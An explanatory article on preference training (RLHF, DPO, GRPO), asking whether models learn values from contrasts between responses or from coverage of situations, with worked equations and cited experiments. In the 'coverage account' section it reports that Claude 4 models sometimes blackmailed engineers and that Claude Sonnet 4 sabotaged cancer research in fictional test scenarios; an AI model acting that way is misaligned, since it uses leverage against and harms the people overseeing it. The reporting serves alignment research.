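# Do Models Learn Values from Contrasts or from Coverage of Situations?

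## What preference training is and the two accounts of what it teaches

Preference training shapes a large language model's behavior through comparisons. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favor it over the other. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and remains a standard stage in building an AI assistant. Developers use it to train tone and helpfulness, and also traits closer to character, such as honesty or refusing to help with a crime.

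Preference datasets vary in how much and in what respects the two responses to each prompt differ, and in how many kinds of situation the prompts cover. Researchers disagree about which of these has more influence on the trained model's values. The answer affects how developers should spend a limited data budget, and how far people can trust an assistant in situations its training prompts didn't cover.

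### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example: after the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

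Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble example responses and train the model to imitate them token by token, after which it answers "Paris". The loss, the number that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining, except that developers leave out the prompt's tokens.

Suppose a student pastes in a scholarship essay and asks whether it is ready to send. The essay has a wrong date and doesn't answer the assigned question. Response A praises the opening and then points out both faults. Response B calls the essay superb and tells the student to send it. SFT on response A makes the model more likely to produce A's wording after this prompt. It doesn't use response B, because SFT doesn't train on rejected responses.

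A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response A and a rejected response B. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered such pairs for an early assistant. Paid workers held open-ended conversations with a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. Preference data still has this format, but in many current datasets a strong model rates the responses instead. Some datasets involve no rating. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

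### The route through a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its classic form, uses the pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores to choices:

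$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that response A beats response B, given the prompt $x$. $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the reward model scores the candid response to the student at 2.0 and the flattering one at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives the candid response an 82% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible.

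The formula uses only the difference between the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that the predicted preferences therefore stay the same when an amount that depends only on the prompt is added to every score. So the student's pair gives information about how candor ranks against flattery for this essay, but not about how a response to this prompt compares with a response to another prompt.

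Reinforcement learning is the second step. The language model writes fresh responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In symbols, developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where the first term is the average score of the model's own responses $y$ and the second is a penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after SFT, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For the student's prompt the model might now write a response C that mentions the wrong date and leaves out the larger fault. No labeler ever saw C. Whether training encourages it depends on the score that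 the reward model extrapolates from pairs like A and B. The penalty is there partly because such scores become unreliable as responses stray from the kind on which the reward model learned.

### The direct route

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on the subject, derives it in four steps. The objective above has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the rescaling factor cancel, since it depends on the prompt alone. Maximizing the probability of the choices in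 the data then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \,\vert\, x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \,\vert\, x)$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of pairs in it, so the loss is an average over pairs.
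- $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ its chosen response and $y_r$ its rejected response.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
- $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the shift in a response's log-probability since training began, measured from the reference model.
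- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developers pick. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $\sigma$ the logistic function from before.

At the start the two models are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss on the student's pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the candid response by 5 and lowers that of the flattering response by 5, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 1, the implied probability that the candid response is preferred rises to 73%, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

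Both routes remain in use. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better in comparisons, and that DPO persists because it is much simpler. Preference training is a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. Modern assistants also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and in some 2026 recipes, developers train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

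On either route, the loss is an average over only the prompts in the training data. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how changes to its shared parameters carry over to them, and the mathematics above does not determine this.

### Values, contrasts and coverage

A situation is the setting a model must act in, as the prompt, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any tools define it. With that in hand, the main terms are these:

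| Term | Meaning | Example about honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A disposition that shows as a consistent choice across many situations | The model admits unwelcome facts about a user's essay, a client's product and its own failed code |
| Response contrast | The difference between better and worse responses to the same prompt | "Two faults need fixing" against "Superb, send it" |
| Situation contrast | The difference between two similar prompts that call for different behavior | A user asks whether a false claim is true, or asks for the same claim as a line for a liar in a play |
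| Prompt coverage | How much of the range of situations a model will meet appears in its training prompts | Prompts about essays alone leave out the coding agent that must report a failed test |
| Response coverage | How much of the range of responses a model might give appears in its training data | Pairs that contain only blunt lies leave out the misleading half-truth |

A value is defined by behavior, so one candid verdict on one essay does not show that a model has that value. Response contrast occurs within a single preference pair, while situation contrast requires at least two prompts.

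Theoretical work on "coverage" in preference training mostly concerns responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model that produced the training responses. The ratio is large when a model $\pi$ favors responses that the reference would almost never produce. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best model only if this ratio stays bounded for every possible model. Reinforcement learning needs the bound only for models near the reference, because it samples the model's current responses and directly penalizes drift from the reference. The prompts in the proof all come from one fixed distribution, so the theorem does not apply to unfamiliar situations.

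### The contrast account

According to the contrast account, a preference pair teaches a direction of improvement that the pretrained model can already apply to other situations. For example, the model has learned something about candor and flattery from millions of human examples in pretraining, so the pair only has to indicate which one to favor.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the clearest case for the contrast account in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In their simplest experiment, a small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. They trained it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, and on new prompts it then averaged 81.1. SFT on the same three-heading responses lowered the original average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the original average almost unchanged. The model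 had evidently learned from the pairs to write more headings, rather than to write three. However, the number of headings is very different from a value, and the test prompts were new but not chosen to cover new kinds of situation.

In their larger experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, paired with worse ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Across 11 benchmarks, it matched Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data came from far stronger systems. The result is good evidence that chosen responses need not be excellent, but it shows little about how many prompts are needed, because both models were trained on the same large and varied set of prompts.

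*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why a direction learned in one situation would hold in another. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. Someone who tells a student about the faults in an essay would probably also admit to a failed test, so training on the essay example should shift both behaviors. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, are unsure how complete this explanation is.

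The LIMA paper of 2023 had already made a stronger claim in the same direction. It held that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it a style, for which a small set of examples is enough. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general picture, because a few thousand examples can transform how a model chats without improving it on harder tasks, and developers now spend heavily on training after pretraining. His objection is mostly about capabilities, so values may still need less data than mathematics does.

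### The coverage account

According to the coverage account, trained behavior is reliable only in situations similar to those in the training data. In other situations, the model falls back on its pretraining prior, the tendencies it learned from its initial training text.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, came to this view while investigating why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. In these scenarios the models had tools and acted on their own, but their training in good conduct had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The team considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the blackmail, or whether the behavior had spread from some other part of training, and concluded that the lack of good-conduct training for such scenarios was largely responsible.

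In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar pattern, with the effects of training fading on tests less like the training data. Researchers trained one copy of a model on fictional documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. The copies differed clearly on multiple-choice questions close to those documents, but scored about the same on most chat tests. On tests that involved taking actions, neither differed on average from a model that had seen no such documents. The training used documents rather than preference pairs, so the result supports the coverage account only by analogy.

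### What each account predicts

| Test | Contrast account | Coverage account |
|---|---|---|
| Add prompts | Small gains once the pairs make the direction clear | Continued gains, as long as the prompts bring new kinds of situation |
| Add responses per prompt | Gains, because more comparisons pin the direction down | Better choices on familiar prompts, little change elsewhere |
| Train on very few prompts | The value appears broadly if the pairs isolate it well | The value appears near those prompts and weakens away from them |
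| Test in an unfamiliar setting | The value carries over | Behavior slides back toward the pretraining prior |

Adding prompts does not cleanly separate the two accounts. Ten thousand more essay prompts would barely widen coverage. And if the candid response is longer in most of the essay pairs, the model could learn to prefer either candor or length, so adding prompts where the candid response isn't longer would help under the contrast account too. Better tests use very few prompts or an unfamiliar setting, because the model would then have to learn from a clean contrast without broad coverage.

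The accounts can both be partly right, because the contrast between responses can determine which disposition a model acquires while the spread of prompts determines where it takes effect. Kutasov and colleagues report evidence for and against the coverage account. Misconduct in the blackmail-style tests fell substantially when they added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based training, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the model didn't need the tools. But 3 million tokens of plain chat, in which the model advised a user on an ethical dilemma, improved results on those tests as much as roughly 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble them. Training the model to give advice in chat thus also changed how it acted when using tools. Neither experiment used preference pairs (the advice data was SFT), so the results bear more on how values spread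 than on what a comparison adds.

A smaller finding from the same work fits both accounts. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the story was named Claude, and more often when it had another name. Training had shaped the model's behavior as a particular character, and changing the character's name weakened that effect.

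## What a model learns from one pair of responses

The two accounts already disagree about what a model learns from a single preference pair. The candid and flattering responses to the student's essay differ in honesty, but also in length, tone and many smaller ways, and the loss does not specify which difference the developers had in mind.

### The gradient of one comparison

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers, called features, that describe response $y$ to prompt $x$: how honest it is, how long, and so on. Let the score be $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with one weight in $w$ for each feature. The Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is then

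$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)$$

where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives the gradient, and a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient changes the weights:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\,\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta)\,\Delta, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta)\,\Delta$$

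The factor $\sigma(-w\cdot\Delta)$ is the probability of the wrong choice under the current scores. It equals one half when the two responses tie and shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. It affects only the length of the step, which is always in the direction of $\Delta$.

Any feature with the same value in both responses has a zero in $\Delta$, so its weight doesn't change. This includes everything the prompt alone determines, such as the topic of the essay or the language of the question, and anything else the two responses share. If both are equally polite, the pair has no effect on the weight for politeness. For the same reason, a model would learn little about values from a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses mostly express the same ones, however many pairs it contained.

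A language model under DPO has no explicit list of features, but its update has the same form. Rafailov and colleagues derived it along with the method:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g(y_c)-g(y_r)\big], \qquad g(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $m$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and the bracket is the parameter change that would make the chosen response more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected one more likely. Anything the two changes share cancels. In a network, the prompt still affects the update because both changes depend on it, but it can't change the parameters by itself.

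SFT on the candid response uses only the first term in the bracket. It subtracts nothing, so it reinforces everything about that response, including its politeness and its English. SFT can therefore teach things that no comparison between two polite English responses would.

### Two pairs from two situations

Suppose a reward model has two features, honesty and length, with both weights starting at zero and a step size of 1. In the essay pair, the candid response is one unit more honest and one unit longer than the flattering one, so $\Delta=(1,1)$. The scores tie, so the factor is one half and the weights become (0.5, 0.5), giving honesty and length equal credit.

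More passes over the same pair don't help, because the two weights keep rising together. A second pass takes both to about 0.77. This reward model assigns a short honest response and a long dishonest one the same 50% chance of being the better response.

The other pair comes from a different situation, in which a shop owner asks whether a product page can promise two days of battery life when tests showed twenty hours. The chosen response is a short no, and the rejected one is a long, enthusiastic rewrite of the page, so $\Delta=(1,-1)$.

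| Step | Difference in honesty | Difference in length | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (0, 0) |
| Essay pair | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Product pair | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |

With the weights from the essay pair, the two product responses score equally, since 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the factor is again one half. The update adds (0.5, −0.5) to the weights, which returns the weight on length to zero. The reward model now gives the short honest response a 73% chance of being preferred to the long dishonest one.

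The reversed length separated the two features, and a second essay pair could also have reversed the length. Varied situations help because accidental differences tend to change between them while the value stays the same. But some features are tied to the situation itself. Suppose the reward model has a third feature, "honest about essays". In essay pairs this feature always changes with general honesty, so essay pairs alone can't separate them, however varied their lengths. With the product pair included, general honesty ends at 1 and honesty about essays at 0.5, because only one of the two pairs contributed to the narrower feature.

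A linear model that starts from zero splits the credit evenly between features that always occur together. A pretrained network doesn't have to, because it learns some patterns much more easily than others. If general candor is one of the easy patterns, the essay pair may be enough to teach it, as the contrast account holds. If the network more easily learns a pattern limited to feedback on student writing, it will need examples from other situations.

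### When a whole group of responses competes

Reinforcement learning seems at first to escape this, because each response gets a score of its own. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from 2024, shows why it doesn't. As *Range-GRPO* (2026) sets it out, the model writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and training weights each response by its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

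where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average score and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the group's scores. Responses above the average become likelier and those below it less likely. When every response gets the same score, all the advantages are zero.

A little algebra turns this into pairs. Write $g_i$ for the parameter change that would make response $i$ likelier, and leave out the division by $\sigma_r$, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The update for one prompt is then

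$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}(r_i-\bar r)\,g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

The right side sums over every pair of responses in the group. Each pair contributes a difference of the same kind as in DPO, weighted by the gap between the two scores. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the update is proportional to the best response's change minus the worst's. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the update. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, but not the direction of the update for that prompt.

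*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves GRPO's link to DPO for rewards that only mark responses as right or wrong. The group update is then a positive multiple of the difference between the average change for the preferred responses and the average change for the others. The proof leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Many versions of GRPO also add a penalty for drift from the reference model.

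In practice, GRPO and DPO differ mainly in where the contrast comes from. GRPO needs the model's own responses to differ. If the model flatters the student in every sample, all the scores are equally low and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A DPO pair can include a candid response from another writer.

### A direction with no stopping point

The bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues shows what happens when a contrast is about as clean as it can be. The full set of runs makes the pattern clearer:

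| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Average headings on new prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with nine headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with three | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three preferred over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three against three | 6.1 |

After training to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, the model made nearly every word a heading, although no response in those pairs had more than three. Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, so the difference between the responses must have been the cause. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead moved the model toward its examples, but it didn't match them exactly. After SFT on responses with nine headings, the model wrote almost 25.

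The loss explains the overshoot. A model that already ranks three headings above two can still lower $-\log\sigma(m)$ by widening the margin, and every pair in the data pushed it in the same direction. The shrinking factor, a larger $\beta$, a smaller step size and a shorter run all slow this down, but none of them depends on the right number of headings. To teach a limit, the data would need pairs in which the response with more headings loses. The same should hold for a value. Pairs in which candor beats flattery don't show how much candor is enough, and a developer who also wants tact needs pairs in which a kind and candid response beats a brutal one.

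Geng and colleagues then asked whether a direction is also enough when the quality of the whole response is at stake. They removed from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger, and trained two Llama models on what remained. In a separate test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to 50,000 prompts over those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills:

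| Model and pairs | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own responses over its sibling's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

Training the model to imitate the chosen responses hurt in every case, while training it to prefer them to something worse helped. When the team reversed the last set of pairs, the average fell to 63.2. But the gains were small, far smaller than the jump in headings. A model can't get better at mathematics just by doing more of something, the way it can add headings without limit. Many values are probably more like headings, because a model that can already write a candid response or a refusal needs no new skill to do so more often.

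The comparison with Tülu 3, on 271,000 prompts, gave larger gains. The starting model averaged 57.2 over the 11 benchmarks. Training on Tülu 3's preference data, which used chosen responses from much larger models and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000, raised the average to 63.0. Training on pairs with the chosen response always from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised it to 63.4. GPT-4o rated those chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3's. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which itself averaged only 45.8, and the rejected ones came from a still smaller model, the trained model still reached 59.3.

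These are small models from 2024, but the method has outlived them: the pairs behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 follow the same idea.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. A student is trained to prefer a stronger teacher's answers to a weaker teacher's. The student and both teachers are each represented by an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and their accuracy depends only on the angle between their arrow and the true one. Training moves the student, on average, in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's. Each teacher's arrow is mostly error, but the difference still points partly in the true direction because the stronger teacher's arrow is closer to it. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely line up with the student's. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70%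 and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

Their proof requires training to stop in time. For typical teachers of those strengths, the geometry shows that the best stopping point lifts the student from 80% to only about 80.2%. If training never stopped, the student would end up pointing along the difference itself, at about 57%, which is worse than either teacher. In this model, too, the contrast gives a good direction to move in, but how far the student moves has to be limited by the length of training.

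### How good the chosen response has to be

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and the quality of the rejected ones matters little. The researchers trained the same Tülu model as Geng and colleagues. For each prompt, they gathered five responses, ranked them by a reward model's score, and built datasets that varied only the chosen response or only the rejected one.

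The main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how often a model's chat responses beat those of a fixed opponent, with a correction for length. The starting model won 12.7% of the time. Training it on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts to prefer the best response to the worst raised its win rate to 36.5%. Replacing the worst response with the second best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. Keeping the worst response and replacing the best with the second worst lowered it to 25.8%.

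That comparison isn't quite fair, because a better chosen response also widens the gap when the rejected one stays the same. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets to separate the two:

| Change to the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap kept about equal | 24.3% → 33.0% |
| Better chosen responses, small gap kept about equal | 21.3% → 28.4% |
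| Same chosen responses, gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | 28.4% → 29.2% |

Gaps here are differences in the reward model's score. Better chosen responses gained seven to nine points, and wider gaps about one.

Their theory points the same way at first sight. If the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

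$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model copies the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses roughly limits how good the trained model can get. They also prove that, for small $\beta$, DPO against the model's own fresh responses is nearly the same as SFT on the chosen ones with a penalty for drift. In practice the two methods scored similarly, at 37.6% and 35.8%.

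But the ceiling depends on that choice of rejected responses, and under the same formula the model can go past the chosen responses when the rejected ones are worse than its own. Suppose heading counts follow Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts, with averages of 3 in the chosen responses, 2 in the rejected ones and 5.9 in the reference model's. The formula then gives an average of $5.9\times1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is about 9 headings at $\beta=1$ and about 340 at $\beta=0.1$, so it predicts the kind of overshoot that Geng and colleagues observed.

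Pan and colleagues also prove that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. This can be true only if training adjusts each response separately. In a real network, responses share parameters, and the model with 81 headings learned to write responses unlike any in its training pairs.

The experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they roughly matched the level of the model being trained, and added little beyond that. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already wide enough, making the rejected response worse would do little, as they found. If their poorer chosen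 responses were well below the Tülu model's level, improving them should have helped a lot. Neither assumption can be checked directly, because the two teams measured quality on different scales.

The AlpacaEval scores are easier to compare. Training on the weak Qwen pairs brought the Tülu model to 36.1%, even though the chosen responses came from a 3-billion-parameter model. That is almost exactly the score Pan and colleagues got with their best chosen responses, and it is higher than the 32.8% from Tülu 3's expensive data. Geng and colleagues used over six times as many prompts, which may explain part of this result.

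Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, because code could check whether each response met the prompt's constraints, such as a maximum word length or a required sentence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts with four constraints each, then tested it on IFEval, a separate benchmark of checkable instructions. The model scored 79.2 when the chosen responses met all four constraints and the rejected ones met one, and 79.0 when the chosen responses met three and the rejected ones met none. Narrowing the gap between chosen and rejected responses to a single constraint lowered the score by about five points in both cases. Flawed chosen responses therefore worked about as well as perfect ones when the gap was the same size.

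In one remaining disagreement, Pan and colleagues gained almost six points on AlpacaEval by replacing the second-best chosen response with the best while keeping the worst as the rejected response. Geng and colleagues would expect little change. The benchmark may be part of the reason, since AlpacaEval measures the overall impression of a chat response, much as the reward model that ranked the responses does. When Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses while keeping the gap between chosen and rejected responses large and constant, scores rose by only 3 points on a knowledge test and by less than 1 on a mathematics test.

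None of these teams set out to train a value. The closest measure they report is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The Tülu model's score began at 46.8, and training on the weak Qwen pairs raised it to 57.7. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, training the model to prefer the second-worst response over the worst raised the score to 56.1, and training it to prefer the best over the worst raised it to 62.2. Most of the gain came without good chosen responses, but good ones added to it.

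### What makes a contrast useful

The size of the gap is the simplest property to control. A common recipe samples about five responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the highest with the lowest. Results are mixed on whether this pairing is best. Pan and colleagues cite two studies in favor of larger gaps and two in favor of moderate ones. A plateau like the one in Geng and colleagues' data could explain both findings, because widening the gap would then help in a study that started with small gaps but not in one that started with large gaps.

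Some gaps between the chosen and rejected responses make a model worse. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, this happened when the Tülu model was trained to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32-billion or 14-billion one. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it improves as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is especially damaging when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely.

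A wide gap can also consist mostly of differences that nobody wanted. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure of how much of the contrast is useful:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

- $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected response's, and stands in for the wanted difference.
- $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other.
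- $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses.

DCRM is high when a pair differs a lot in reward and little in anything else. Across many training runs, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Choosing pairs only for similarity gave Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, a win rate of 14.8%, against 22.4% for pairs with the highest DCRM. Similarity alone does worse because it removes the wanted differences along with the rest.

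One of their comparisons resembles the example of honesty and length, but with 60,000 prompts. Each prompt had one response from a Gemma model and one from a weaker Mistral model. When they always marked Gemma's response as chosen, the trained models did worse than before on three of four chat measures. The models also picked up Gemma's stylistic habits, such as using more emojis. When a reward model chose the winner instead, about 30% of the chosen responses came from Mistral, and the win rate of a small Llama model rose from 10.3% to 20.0% on the same pairs of responses. The new labels were also more accurate, so the improvement can't all come from breaking the link between quality and Gemma's style. But the result shows that using many prompts does not remove a confound present in all of them.

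This may also explain why a similar shortcut worked for Geng and colleagues. They too always marked one model's responses as chosen, but their two models belonged to the same family and probably wrote in a similar style, so the responses would have differed less in ways other than quality.

To see what the models had learned, Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in the training pairs, and then between a model's responses before and after training. The mix of differences was similar in both. When Llama-2-7B was trained on pairs of its own responses, wanted differences such as greater helpfulness or truthfulness made up 42% of the differences in the pairs and 30% of the changes after training. For the pairs that always favored Gemma, the figures were 36% and 19%. The models therefore picked up unwanted differences at least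 as readily as wanted ones.

Giving both responses the same opening removes some of the noise. A language model's log-probability for a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If two responses begin with the same fifty tokens, those fifty terms cancel in the DPO update, so the update depends only on the tokens from the point where the responses diverge.

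Kim and colleagues tested this with their checkable constraints. They made ordinary pairs by sampling 64 separate responses per prompt. They made pairs with a shared opening by using a tree search, in which the model writes a passage, branches into several continuations and completes each one. They matched the two kinds of dataset for size, number of prompts and number of constraints met.

Shared openings gave a small advantage in most settings, and the advantage was largest when the two responses differed by one constraint. In one comparison, each prompt had four constraints and the chosen response met all of them. When the rejected response met three, the IFEval score was 79.6 with shared openings and 76.7 without. When it met only one, the scores were 79.5 and 79.2. This fits the cancellation, since unrelated changes of wording obscure a small difference more easily than a large one. Kim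 and colleagues also found that mixing pairs with large and small differences often worked better than using either kind alone.

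## Whether learned rankings hold on new prompts

A model that learned to favor candor from a set of training pairs can fail on a new essay in two ways. It may not recognize which of two responses is candid, or it may recognize the candid one and still write a flattering one. Researchers test recognition by giving the model two responses and checking which it scores higher. They test production by having the model write responses and measuring their win rate against responses from another source.

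### Telling the better response from the worse

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs in which a language model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy is the share in which the chosen response's log-probability has risen more, or fallen less, than the rejected one's since training began. The DPO loss depends only on these changes, so a model can have high reward accuracy but low ranking accuracy.

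Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy in open chat models. The models were from 2023 and early 2024, so the scores are dated, but the explanation for them still applies to DPO. Llama 2, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Gemma chat models mostly scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset they scored 40% to 42%, which is below chance. Length was part of the reason, because each extra token lowers a response's probability and chosen responses tend to be longer. Adjusting for length raised the scores to 53% or 54%. Without that adjustment, perfect optimization would have given median scores between 93% and 99% over a range of $\beta$ values.

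The gap comes mostly from the reference model's initial log-probabilities. Let $c$ be its log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. Chen and colleagues prove that a model trained with DPO ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Suppose the flattering response to the student's essay starts 50 units of log-probability ahead, which can happen just because the candid one is a few dozen tokens longer. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.007 before the order changes. Raising the candid response by 5 units and lowering the flattering one by 5, as in the earlier example, cuts the loss to 0.31 but leaves the flattering response 40 units ahead.

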